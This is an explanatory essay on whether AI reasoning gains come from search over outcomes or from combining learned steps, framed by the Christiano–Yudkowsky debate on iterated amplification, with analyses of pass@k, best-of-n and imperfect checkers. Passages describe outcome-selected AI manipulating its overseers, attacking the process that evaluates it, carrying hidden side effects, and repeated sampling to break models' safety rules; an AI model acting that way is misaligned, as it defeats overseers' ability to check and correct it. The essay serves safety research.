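# Test-time search and outcome-trained reasoning as evidence on where AI capability comes from

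## What is the dispute about iterated amplification?

Test-time search means having a trained AI model produce many full or partial answers to a problem and keeping the best. Outcome training rewards a model only for its final result, such as a correct answer or a program that passes its tests. Since 2024, these two practices have given large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, much of their ability to reason. They also bear on an older argument about how to build powerful AI safely. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed a method called iterated amplification. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, doubted that it could work.

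A base model is a neural network trained only to predict text, most of it written by people. A chain of thought is the intermediate text a model writes before its final answer. In reinforcement learning, a model tries things and receives rewards, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) to make rewarded behavior more likely. Outcome training is one kind of reinforcement learning. Distillation trains a model to produce in one quick pass what a slower or larger process produced.

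Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about where AI capability comes from. One possible source is search over outcomes, which means generating options, scoring them by their results, and keeping the best, whatever steps led there. Christiano hoped to rely on a safer method, chaining together familiar steps that a person can judge one at a time.

### How amplification works

Christiano proposed iterated amplification because many tasks lack a good training signal. A program can score a game of Go and a person can label a photograph, but a plan for a city's transit system is hard to score. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, point out that data on the system's long-term performance would take ten years to arrive. Developers therefore tend to use a proxy that is easy to measure, such as user satisfaction, but an AI that maximizes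 it may learn to manipulate the people who give the ratings.

Their alternative begins with a person and an untrained model. The person receives a question, thinks of a smaller question that would help, and passes it to a copy of the model. After a few of these subquestions, the person combines the answers to answer the original question. The person and the copies form the amplified system, which is slower than a single copy but somewhat better if the copies' answers are useful. The model then trains to predict the amplified system's answers directly, a step called distillation. The improved model becomes the new helper, and the cycle repeats.

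Even slight help is enough, since the model can still learn from ten copies that do 10% better than one. More importantly, the process never uses an external measure of success. The person implicitly defines a good answer by how they divide questions and weigh the replies. With the transit plan, the person might ask separately about usefulness, cost and risks, and would then have to decide how much each matters. Christiano and colleagues wanted the model to learn those value judgments along with the competence.

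For example, one of their test problems is to find where the card in position 5 ends up after 12 shuffles of 64 cards, where every shuffle follows the same fixed rule. The overseer asks one copy of the model where a card in position 5 lands after six shuffles. Suppose the reply is 41. The overseer then asks another copy where a card in position 41 lands after six more shuffles. If the reply is 17, the overseer answers 17. Writing σ for one shuffle, this is σ¹²(5) = σ⁶(σ⁶(5)). For an odd number of shuffles, the overseer does the same and then looks up one extra shuffle in the rule.

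At the start, the model answers at random. The overseer gets only questions about two or three shuffles right, because it can answer those from the rule without help. The model learns these answers, which then help the overseer answer questions about four to seven shuffles, then eight to fifteen, and so on up to 63. Each round roughly doubles the number of shuffles the overseer can handle, and nobody supplies the correct answers for 63 shuffles.

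Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five algorithmic problems of this sort, including finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points. The model learned all five. It was at worst modestly slower to learn than a comparison model trained on correct answers, and it used about twice as much computation per question. Training required between 6,000 and 24,000 queries to the overseer for each of the five problems, while the comparison model needed tens of millions of examples. To save the overseer's time, they trained a second network to imitate how the overseer split questions and combined replies, and used it to generate most of the training data.

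This is decent evidence that the training loop is stable. It is little evidence about the dispute, because the experiments replaced the person with a hand-written program that already had a correct way to split each problem. Christiano and colleagues conceded that the experiments don't show whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks.

Distillation also copies the answers without the steps that produced them, so the trained model may solve a problem very differently from the way the overseer decomposed it. Christiano and colleagues counted this as an advantage, since solving the pieces of a problem independently is often inefficient. But it also means that training through small, judgeable steps does not guarantee a model that reasons that way.

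Christiano calls the idealized version of iterated amplification HCH, a recursive abbreviation for "humans consulting HCH". Imagine a person called Hugh with a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had that same machine. Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. No real model imitates anyone perfectly, and no computer could run the whole tree. The idealization is useful because it separates the question of whether this bureaucracy of Hughs could solve hard problems in a way that served Hugh's aims from the question of whether actual training would come close enough to it. Optimism that HCH could solve hard problems rests on the thesis that difficult insights are chains of easier ones, so a sufficiently general reasoner can get anywhere given enough copies and enough time.

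Christiano (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, called DeepMind's Go program a proof of concept for iterated amplification, because it improved by training a network to predict the results of a compute-intensive search that the network itself guided. He cautioned that running the same kind of search to achieve a simple goal in the real world would not keep a system aligned, that is, acting as the people it serves intend. He thought a system that was already close to aligned might stay aligned if it were allowed to "think longer".

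### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky set out his doubts in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), which he wrote in March and published that May with Christiano's replies inserted between the paragraphs. He begins with how the properties of a whole relate to those of its parts. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following rules for manipulating symbols, so that the room produces fluent Chinese replies. Searle argued that nothing there understands Chinese. Yudkowsky concludes instead that the room can understand Chinese even though the man does not, and that, similarly, the man cannot express his own taste when the room orders from a restaurant.

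On this view, good intentions matter no more than the man's taste in food. In earlier conversations Christiano had described people who each live for a single day and pass work around by phone number, none of them with any picture of the whole. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". Even if everyone in it were kind, honest and allowed to depart from the rules when something looked wrong, that would not help if the problem lay in thoughts that none of them could follow.

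He then named a task he thought such a system could not do, inventing Hessian-free optimization. Training a neural network means adjusting its weights to reduce some measure of error. Ordinary methods use only the slope of the error. A second-order method also uses the curvature, which is how the slope changes, and the Hessian is the table of second derivatives that describes it. For a network with millions of weights, this table is far too big to write down. Hessian-free optimization gets much of the benefit of a second-order method by computing only how the table acts on particular directions. Martens, in *Deep learning via Hessian-free optimization*, used the technique to train deep networks and beat earlier published results on the same tasks without the preparatory training stage then in common use.

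Yudkowsky chose Hessian-free optimization as his example because it has no everyday metaphor, though he admitted it was out of fashion by 2018. Acceleration gives most people a feel for a second derivative, but he could think of nothing comparable that would let someone without real calculus use Hessian-free optimization in a design, let alone invent it. In the example, each agent starts out knowing arithmetic, is bright enough to grasp algebra by evening, and then stops. The agents get only one day because, as Yudkowsky understood the plan, training needed many complete examples of people at work, and there could never be enough month-long examples.

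A succession of such agents might get to Hessian-free optimization in two ways, and in both the capability comes from something other than the agents' own understanding. The agents might carry out, symbol by symbol, the instructions of a program that is itself an advanced AI. The program would then invent the technique, and the agents would not know what else it was doing. Or there might be so many agents that together they amount to an evolutionary search for outputs the agents approve of. Yudkowsky expected such a search to find ways of manipulating the agents, who "are not secure systems".

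Much of the dispute depends on how short-lived and limited the agents are. Yudkowsky allowed that a civilization of long-lived Christianos "could do nice things", but he doubted that people with an IQ of 90 who lived for one day would ever invent the wheel. One commenter on the post gave the example of companies, which do things no single employee could do and stay more or less on course because executives have a rough view of the whole. The discussion did not settle whether a tree of one-day workers could have anything like executives.

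His argument about Go is probably the more serious of the two because it does not rely on short lives. Tree search in Go looks ahead through possible moves, and a longer search finds better ones. A network can learn to predict part of what a search would find, and the next search can start from those predictions, so the program improves with each round. Throughout this process, the results of finished games provide an external check on the search.

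Yudkowsky then considers a system with no outside check on its judgments. His example is a recurrent network, one that feeds its internal state back into itself, whose choice of move gets somewhat better the longer it runs. A naive amplifier trains a second network to jump straight to the state that the first one reaches after 100 iterations. It starts the first network from there, lets it run for another 200, and trains again. This has the same form as amplification followed by distillation. But if the original network's play levels off at some strength, the whole chain levels off with it, because nothing outside the network indicates whether its later evaluation of a position is better than its earlier one. Yudkowsky concludes that amplification can get only as far as the starting agent would by thinking forever.

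The card-shuffling experiment does not answer this. Nothing checked the system's final answers, and it kept improving only because the overseer's rule for splitting questions was mathematically correct. Whoever wrote that rule supplied the guarantee that the win signal provides in Go. Nobody has such a rule for a transit plan or a new algorithm. Go is also a poor test of whether a system has kept its aims while growing stronger, because, as Alex Mennen (2018) observed in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, people tend to measure a Go program on a single axis and do not distinguish its alignment from its capability.

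### Christiano's replies

Christiano called the difficulties legitimate and agreed with much of Yudkowsky's account of them, but he denied that his case rested on aligned parts adding up to an aligned whole. "Unalignment isn't a thing that magically happens," he wrote in the exchange with Yudkowsky, arguing that particular optimization pressures produce it. His plan was to build weak agents that contain no problematic optimization, combine them in a way that adds capability without introducing any, and repeat. He granted that a group of aligned agents could still end up carrying out an unaligned optimization, and that the plan would then face the original problem again.

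The dispute is therefore about whether capability can grow in the way iterated amplification requires. Christiano said the disagreement was about "the decomposability of cognitive work" and wanted to settle it with experiments on simple tasks where he and Yudkowsky expected different results. He ruled out Hessian-free optimization as a test because machine learning in 2018 was far from able to invent new algorithms.

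Christiano replied to the argument about Go by agreeing that amplification does no better than letting a person think for arbitrarily long. He did not see this as a strong objection, because he believed that people, even with only a short time each, eventually converge on good enough answers. His reply relies on an assumption about human thought where Go relies on a referee. The assumption may well be true, but nothing in the exchange tests it. In a comment on a later repost of his AlphaGo Zero essay, Christiano agreed that the Go program is "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general and more likely to be stable, and said this was part of the motivation for the card-shuffling experiments and the others that accompanied them.

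Readers questioned decomposition in the comments under Yudkowsky's post. One thought it plausible that large teams of scientists with a week each could reproduce any human intellectual progress, but doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match a single scientist with a week. With so little time, the reader argued, people would become "human transistors" in a computation that none of them understood. Christiano replied that people can distribute any work they can formalize. He thought intuition mostly helps people reach conclusions faster than formal methods would, and that using more people can make up for the lost speed.

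Christiano was less comfortable with flashes of insight. He suggested that if a creative step can't be broken into smaller ones, the system can imitate it by brute force, collecting a large number of proposals and searching among them for one that works. Sampling many answers and keeping one that passes a check, which became a standard way to raise language models' scores, has the same form. He worried that the search, as a powerful optimization, might find a proposal that attacks the process evaluating it. He hoped that the task of evaluating proposals securely could be decomposed even where the task of inventing them could not. This weakens the picture in which capability comes only from familiar steps, because the system now includes some search over outcomes, and its safety depends on the process that evaluates the proposals.

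Christiano had expected experiments to give good demonstrations within one or two years that people could break up tasks like the design of Hessian-free optimization without each person's work being reduced to mechanical steps. When a reader asked two years later, he reported reasonable progress on easier problems, including some in physics, but said it had been much slower than he had hoped. In *Capability amplification* (2019), Christiano also rated this part of his program as less tractable than the other research problems he had outlined.

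### Why the source of capability matters

Despite his criticism, Yudkowsky recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use, because the proposal might avoid a problem with training on results. Suppose that a developer rewards an AI for writing programs that solve a Rubik's Cube. The developer can easily check that a program solves the cube, but checking that it does nothing else is much harder. Yudkowsky's example was a program that also manipulates the computer's memory to send out mobile phone signals. Training on results selects for the property that the developer can test, regardless of what else comes with it. An exact imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid this problem because it would have only that person's properties.

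Neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano thought exact imitation was realistic. Yudkowsky considered it harder than superhuman performance, just as imitating the old Go master Shusaku well enough to fool a scholar is harder than beating him. Christiano agreed and planned instead to have a smarter overseer, built by earlier rounds of amplification, inspect the reasoning of the model in training. His argument still rested on the absence of problematic optimization.

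Yudkowsky also said that he could be interested in a scheme that ran perhaps 20 times slower than its rivals, but not one that ran a million times slower. Christiano was stricter and thought even a tenfold slowdown almost hopeless. A safe method that is much weaker than search over outcomes does not solve the problem either of them had in mind, because some other developer will use the stronger method.

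The gains since 2024 matter to this dispute because they came from applying search over outcomes to base models, which learn by imitating human text and so roughly resemble the imitators Christiano and Yudkowsky were discussing. The search made these models much better at reasoning, but its use does not prove that it was necessary. If it mostly taught models to chain together steps they already had, a process that judges each step might reach the same answers and still be practical to run. Christiano's premise would then survive, although Yudkowsky's worry about the whole would still need an answer. The prospects for amplification are worse if the gains depended on using trial and error to find moves that no overseer would have suggested or recognized as good. An amplified system without those moves would fall behind its competitors unless it ran the same search over outcomes, and running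 that search would remove the premise of the argument for its safety.

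## How can searching over outcomes be told apart from combining learned steps?

Searching over outcomes and combining learned steps use different information to decide whether to keep a step. A search over outcomes keeps a step because of the result it led to, or the result the system predicts, so the step can be odd or even wrong. A system that combines learned steps uses moves it already makes fairly reliably in other settings, and a judge can accept or reject each move without knowing how the attempt will end. The safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes a similar distinction between consequentialism and imitation.

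Ought (2022), a nonprofit research lab, illustrates the contrast with an AI that advises a business. Developers could train the adviser on returns, so it favors decisions that look good in hindsight. They could instead train it to imitate decisions that a human supervisor, helped by AI tools, approves in advance. A mixed design would propose only actions that look reasonable beforehand, then use an opaque predictor of long-term returns to choose among them. Ought therefore describes a spectrum from process-based to outcome-based systems. Many real systems are mixed, so it usually makes more sense to ask how much of the selection is based on outcomes, and at which stages.

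### Where outcomes can do the selecting

Selection by outcome can happen at test time, in training, or inside the model. At test time, a checker, a score or a vote picks one of a finished model's answers, and the weights don't change. Selection in training, as in outcome training, does change the weights, and afterwards the model may write a single answer straight through. In internal search, the model compares options by their consequences, either in its chain of thought or in the hidden computation behind each word. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition* defines consequentialist reasoning as choosing an action because of its predicted consequences, and internal search fits that definition.

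Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, argues that people use "optimization" for two different things. A selection process tries many options, gets feedback on each, and outputs one at the end. A control process acts only once and can't go back and compare alternatives. For example, the guidance system of a heat-seeking missile has a single flight in which to correct its course, and every correction affects the outcome. Picking the best of 100 sampled answers is selection, while a model writing one answer is closer to control.

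Searching over outcomes and combining learned steps are often nested, one inside the other. A chess program has to make each real move once, but it compares many moves first. Engineers also use search to build controllers, such as when they train a network in simulation to steer a robot. A model that doesn't search when it answers may therefore still have gained its skill through search during training.

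Demski was responding to work on mesa-optimizers, which are trained models that themselves search for options scoring high on some internal objective. A bottle cap is not an optimizer by that definition, although someone optimized it to hold water in. Evan Hubinger, one of the researchers behind the idea, stressed on the podcast AXRP (2021) that such a model's objective is distinct from the one its developers trained it on. Demski thought that a powerful controller with no internal search could still be badly misaligned, but could not explicitly plan a betrayal.

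A result about one of these places does not settle the others. If a checker finds a correct answer among 100 samples, the model can produce that answer, but this doesn't show how it gained the ability. If outcome training raises a model's score, the model may have learned fixed habits rather than search. When a model tries an idea and drops it in its chain of thought, it may simply be imitating the way people write when they are stuck.

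Checking only final answers at test time can take exponentially more computation than checking steps. But Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that learning from outcomes in training is statistically no harder than learning from steps, up to a factor that grows polynomially with the length of the task. Their theorem assumes that the training data cover the relevant behavior well enough.

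### A ten-step example

Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each one right with probability 0.8, independently of the rest. A whole attempt succeeds with probability 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%. With a perfect checker for final answers, the model can keep trying until it succeeds, and the probability of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.107)²⁰, or about 90%. The first success takes 9.3 attempts on average, which is about 93 steps if the model finishes every attempt.

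With a perfect step checker, the model needs far fewer steps, because the checker rejects a wrong step at once and the model retries it. Each step takes 1/0.8 = 1.25 tries on average, so the whole solution takes an average of 12.5 steps. The model and the final answer are the same in both cases, so someone who saw only the accuracy could not tell which method had produced it.

The gap widens quickly as answers get longer. At 50 steps, checking whole answers would take about 3.5 million steps, while checking each step would take 62.5. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) show that for an answer of H steps, filtering complete answers can take 2ᴴ attempts or more, even when the work of selecting step by step is roughly proportional to H.

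Training can also raise the reliability of each step. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, a single ten-step attempt succeeds 60% of the time without a checker. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, make the same calculation for five steps, and find that raising each step's success rate from 30% to 70% raises the overall rate from 0.24% to 16.8%. They then trained models on artificial algebra puzzles, rewarding correct outcomes on single operations but never on combinations of them. The trained models could reliably solve 22.6% of the multi-step problems that the original models had failed in all 128 tries.

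The arithmetic is optimistic because it assumes that errors are independent. Real errors often are not, and a model that cannot do a required step at all will fail however many times it tries.

### When every step is sound but most paths fail

In a variant of the example, every step offers two sound moves, and only one of the 1,024 possible paths reaches the goal. The model picks between the sound moves at random. The step checker still catches mistakes, but it accepts either sound move, so an attempt in which every step passes has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the goal. Adding a final-answer checker and repeating attempts until one passes would take about 12,800 steps.

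Suppose instead that a score identifies the moves from which the goal is still reachable. Then 40% of the model's proposals are acceptable and the solution takes 25 steps. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a score a value function. It estimates later success from the current position, so it provides information about the outcome before the attempt is finished. The savings that Rohatgi and colleagues describe depend on having the true value function, which is usually intractable. Developers can train an approximation on the results of many completed attempts, but its small errors can compound over a long answer.

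Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, gave models problems with this structure. In one of them, the model has to prove that Fae, a cat, is not herbivorous. Once it has established that Fae is a carnivore, it can finish the proof with the rule that no carnivore is herbivorous. It can also conclude that Fae is a mammal, which is valid but doesn't help. GPT-3 and InstructGPT, both early OpenAI models, were good at making valid steps but often chose the wrong one when several were available.

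Later models are much better at this. Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, measure how much search a problem needs by its lookahead, the number of rounds of exploration before the right next move is clear. On an older set of path-finding problems, which needed fewer than two rounds on average, the outcome-trained models DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini scored 96% and 99%, while the ordinary chat models DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o scored 79% and 75%. But the outcome-trained models' accuracy fell abruptly on new problems with much longer lookahead.

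The same ambiguity affects process supervision, which judges individual steps but not necessarily for soundness. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) score a step by how much it changes the probability that another model will reach the correct answer. A step that raises this probability from 0.3 to 0.5 scores 0.2, whether or not it is mathematically sound. They argue that a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to find a solution. Christiano's overseer was supposed to judge whether a step made sense, so a system trained on these scores belongs with search over outcomes, even though it receives feedback at every step.

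Internal search also needs guidance. In *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026) analyze a model that writes an attempt, reflects on where it failed, and tries again with its failed attempts in context. They prove that this can exponentially outperform independent sampling if the reflections reliably find the earliest wrong step. A step counts as wrong if it leaves every correct path, even if the step itself is sound. If the reflections catch errors only in the second half of a ten-step solution, the chance of getting the first step right does not improve over the first 31 attempts.

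A model could learn to prefer useful moves by imitating human text, such as published proofs, which mostly make progress toward a result. If it chose the useful move 90% of the time, a step-checked attempt in the altered example would succeed 35% of the time. Outcome training could produce the same preference, and the two models would behave alike. The difference matters a great deal for amplification, because a human overseer can probably pass on judgment learned from human text but may be unable to supply or recognize judgment learned from outcomes.

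### What pass@k can and cannot show

Most of the evidence on what training adds relies on pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the expected pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The 90% figure above for 20 attempts is a pass@20.

The usual way to estimate it comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, who introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex. They draw n answers to each problem, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and average this quantity over all problems:

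pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, so the fraction is the chance that k answers picked at random from the sample are all wrong. Using the observed success rate c/n as p in 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ is simpler, but the result is too low on average. With four answers, one of them correct, and k = 2, the unbiased estimate is 0.5 and the simple formula gives 0.44.

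Chen and colleagues note that pass@k is equivalent to letting an oracle with prior knowledge of the tests pick the best of k answers. It therefore measures how much a perfect search over outcomes could get from a model, which may be far more than a user without a checker gets. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) use pass@k in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* to find out which problems a model can solve, because a vote or an imperfect scorer could discard a correct answer. In their experiments, base models overtook their outcome-trained versions once k was large.

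Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of probability problems on which an untuned model reached a pass@k of 1 after 8,192 tries, but the whole test set contained only 30 different answers. Guessing at random among 30 answers would reach 98.7% with 128 tries. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) reports pass@k only up to k = 32 because of this problem. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind rare successes by hand. On one set of school problems, they found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems the base model had solved. Guessing inflates pass@k much less when the answer is a program that has to pass a suite of tests.

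For any nonzero p, pass@k approaches 1 as k grows, and even random text would eventually contain a correct proof. Calling an ability "already in the base model" therefore means little unless the ability appears at a k that is practical to run. Failure is also weak evidence of inability, because no success in 128 tries shows only that p is probably below about 0.023. Wang and colleagues treat problems with no success in 128 tries as beyond the model, but their five-step example, with p = 0.0024, would produce at least one success in 128 tries about 27% of the time.

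Rankings can also depend on k. Dragoi and colleagues compare a model that has a 50% chance of solving each problem on any attempt with one that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but at k = 10 the first scores 99.9% and the second still scores 50%. Their alternative, Cover@τ, measures the share of problems a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. At τ = 0.8, the order reverses, and the first model scores 0% while the second scores 50%. Scores also depend on temperature, which controls how random the samples are. For one Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 at k = 1 and 0.8 at k = 100.

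### What each account predicts

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued before anyone had trained language models on outcomes, and neither made predictions about pass@k. The predictions in the table are reconstructed from their positions and applied to outcome-trained models.

| Evidence | If the gains came from searching over outcomes | If the gains came from combining learned steps |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@k | The trained model solves problems that its base model misses at any affordable k | The base model catches up as k grows, at least on short problems |
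| New combinations of skills | Success stays low until rewards or a checker have acted on combinations | Success roughly matches the product of the success rates on the separate steps |
| Tasks without a verifier | Gains are small, because nothing scored the results | Gains carry over wherever the steps are familiar |
| Soundness of steps | Correct answers often rest on flawed or unreadable steps | Correct answers mostly rest on steps a person would accept |

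The pass@k prediction is weaker than it looks. In the altered example, a base model would eventually find the one good path among 1,024, but only with a checker to pick it out. If the base model caught up, that would be evidence that training had added no new steps, but it wouldn't show whether the system could have succeeded without outcomes. A persistent gap is also ambiguous, because slightly better steps multiply into a large difference on long problems.

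Sound steps do not rule out search either, because a model can learn from rewards which sound step to take. Tasks without a verifier probably matter most to Christiano's program, which he designed for problems like the transit plan. Progress on these tasks is also the hardest to measure, since a person has to judge whether the answers have improved.

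## How much is gained by sampling many answers and choosing one?

The simplest form of test-time selection is to sample several complete answers from a trained model and return one of them. The answers differ because the model chooses each word partly at random. If a program can check answers, as a test suite can for code, the system returns one that passes. Without a checker, the two usual methods are majority voting and best-of-n sampling. Majority voting returns the most common final answer, which works for numbers but not for essays. Best-of-n returns the highest-scoring of n answers. The scores usually come from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers are correct or which people would prefer. Some systems combine the two methods by weighting each vote by the answer's score.

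### How far selection can move a model

Selection changes how likely each answer is to come out. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, work out the new probabilities exactly. Let F(y) be the probability that a single sample scores no higher than answer y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two answers tie, best-of-n returns y with probability

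F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

because all n samples must score no higher than y, and at least one of them must be y.

Researchers usually measure how far the new distribution is from the old one by KL divergence. For each answer that best-of-n returns, they find how many times more likely selection has made it, and they average the logarithm of that factor. Beirami and colleagues prove that

KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

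With natural logarithms, the bound on the divergence, log n − (n − 1)/n, is 1.4 for 10 samples, 3.6 for 100 and 8.2 for 10,000. Earlier papers had treated this formula as exact. It is nearly exact when the model rarely writes the same answer twice, because the winner's percentile u among all possible answers then has density nuⁿ⁻¹, and the average of log(nuⁿ⁻¹) is log n − (n − 1)/n. The formula can be far too high when there are only a few possible answers. If a model gives either of two answers with equal probability, selection can at most double the probability of the better one, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula keeps growing with n.

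Sampling ten times as many answers therefore adds only about 2.3 to the bound. Selection also can't make any answer more than n times as likely as it was, because the answer must first appear among the n samples, and this limit matters more for the dispute. If a model writes a particular proof once in a million attempts, choosing the best of 10,000 samples will produce that proof at most 1% of the time, however good the scorer is.

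### Repeated sampling with a checker

Models produce many correct answers that a single attempt misses. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem in mathematics and programming. Their best-known result is on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real GitHub issues that a model must fix by editing code. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model, solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%.

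The 56% is a pass@250 score based on the project's own tests, which a developer facing a new bug may not have yet. For 11.3% of the issues, the same code could also pass the tests on one run and fail on another, but Brown and colleagues got similar results after removing those issues.

Weak models gained the most in relative terms. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of competition programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. Sampling could also save money. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80, while single attempts solved 24.0% for $39 with GPT-4o and 26.7% for $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the eight older Pythia models solved none of the competition programming problems in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspected that Pythia's training data contained too little code.

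In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied how best to use a fixed amount of computation on each question. They sorted 500 competition mathematics problems into five levels of difficulty, according to how often a version of Google's PaLM 2 solved them in 2,048 tries. The model could answer many times independently or, after extra training, revise its own answer repeatedly. Easy questions gained most from revision, and harder ones from a mixture of revisions and fresh attempts. Choosing the best mixture for each level matched best-of-n with as little as a quarter of the computation, for example 64 samples instead of 256. That comparison doesn't count the computation used to estimate each question's difficulty, which took 2,048 samples per question.

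Snell and colleagues also compared the small model with one about 14 times larger, giving both the same total computation. On questions where the small model already had some success, extra attempts could let it beat the larger model. As expected from the limit on selection, extra attempts barely helped on the hardest questions, where it was better to spend the computation on training a larger model.

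### Why coverage follows a power law

Papers on repeated sampling often call pass@k "coverage". Brown and colleagues found that it rises smoothly as samples increase over four orders of magnitude, and that on most tasks the curve roughly fits

−log(pass@k) ≈ ak⁻ᵇ

where a and b are positive constants that depend on the model and the task. When coverage is high, the left side is close to the share of problems still unsolved. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, pointed out that this is odd. A problem that the model solves with probability p stays unsolved after k attempts with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, which falls exponentially, much faster than a power law.

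The unsolved share falls as a power law because a benchmark mixes easy and hard problems. Suppose that p, the chance that one attempt solves a problem, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the benchmark. The average of (1 − p)ᵏ, the chance that k attempts all fail, is then 1/(k + 1), so 10% of problems remain unsolved after 9 attempts and 1% after 99. Each problem's chance of remaining unsolved still falls exponentially, but the problems left over are increasingly those with tiny p. More generally, problems still unsolved after k attempts mostly have p below about 1/k. If the share of problems with p below x shrinks like xᵇ as x approaches zero, the unsolved share shrinks like k⁻ᵇ as k grows.

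Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, that under mild conditions a power law in the average requires this kind of tail. They found such tails in data from Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems and in attempts to make commercial models break their safety rules, where each harmful request counted as a problem. Every request succeeded against Llama 3 8B within the sampling budget, so it had no tail of very hard cases. Its failure rate fell faster than a power law, which is consistent with the theory.

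The shape of a smooth curve therefore mostly reflects how many very hard problems the benchmark contains. It isn't evidence that the model gets better at a problem as it keeps trying. The curve also shows how many more samples the last problems need. With b = 0.5, halving the unsolved share takes four times as many samples, and with b = 0.25, 16 times as many.

### Choosing without a checker

On the MATH benchmark of competition problems, Brown and colleagues raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. They also tried choosing one answer by majority vote, with a reward model, and by a vote weighted by the reward model. Over the same range, the method that improved most went from 40.50% of problems correct to 41.41%.

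Bay and Yearick (2026) explain in *When More Sampling Hurts* why voting levels off. As samples accumulate, the vote settles on the model's most common answer, whether or not it is right. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 30% of the time and a particular wrong answer 40% of the time. A single sample is then right more often than a vote among thousands, which almost always picks the wrong answer even though hundreds of the samples are correct.

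Voting over many samples helps considerably before it levels off. In Bay and Yearick's analysis of a small Llama model, a single sample was right on about 27% of 500 MATH problems, and voting raised this to 45% after about 64 samples. More than half of the model's samples were correct on only 20% of the problems. On many others, the correct answer won with less than half the votes because the wrong votes were spread across different answers.

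Newer studies also find a large gap between coverage and the accuracy of the chosen answer. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), median coverage across 20 model configurations rose from 56% with one sample to 82% with 80. For the configuration with the best single-sample accuracy, choosing the answer with the highest average word probability under the model was less accurate than taking a single sample. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports that doubling the samples from 8 to 16 raised coverage by almost nine points but raised the accuracy of a weighted vote by only about a tenth of a point.

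| Source | Model or task | Samples | One sample | After selection | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MATH | 10,000 | 27% | 41% (vote or reward model) | 98% |
| Bay and Yearick | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, MATH | 256 | 27% | 45% (vote) | 88% |
| *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 80 | 76% | 66% (word probability) | 92% |
| *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* | Hard geometry problems | 16 | 24% | 38% (weighted vote) | 69% |

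The single-sample figure in the first row comes from Bay and Yearick's analysis of the data that Brown and colleagues released. Lucky guesses probably inflate the coverage figures for mathematics, but they would have to be very common to explain gaps of this size.

### When the checker or the scorer makes mistakes

A wrong program can also pass its tests. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models resample answers to each problem in two sets of short Python problems until a program passed the original tests, then ran that program on a much larger hidden set of tests. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. A faulty program turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed the original tests because they used only whole numbers.

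Drawing more samples cannot fix a check that sometimes passes wrong answers. Suppose each attempt is correct with probability c, and wrong but able to pass with probability f. If the system keeps trying until something passes, the result is correct with probability c/(c + f), however many attempts it is allowed. With f at 1%, the result is correct 98% of the time on an easy problem with c at 60%, but only 67% of the time on a hard one with c at 2%. Easy problems pass within a few tries, so answers that pass only after many tries are more likely to be wrong.

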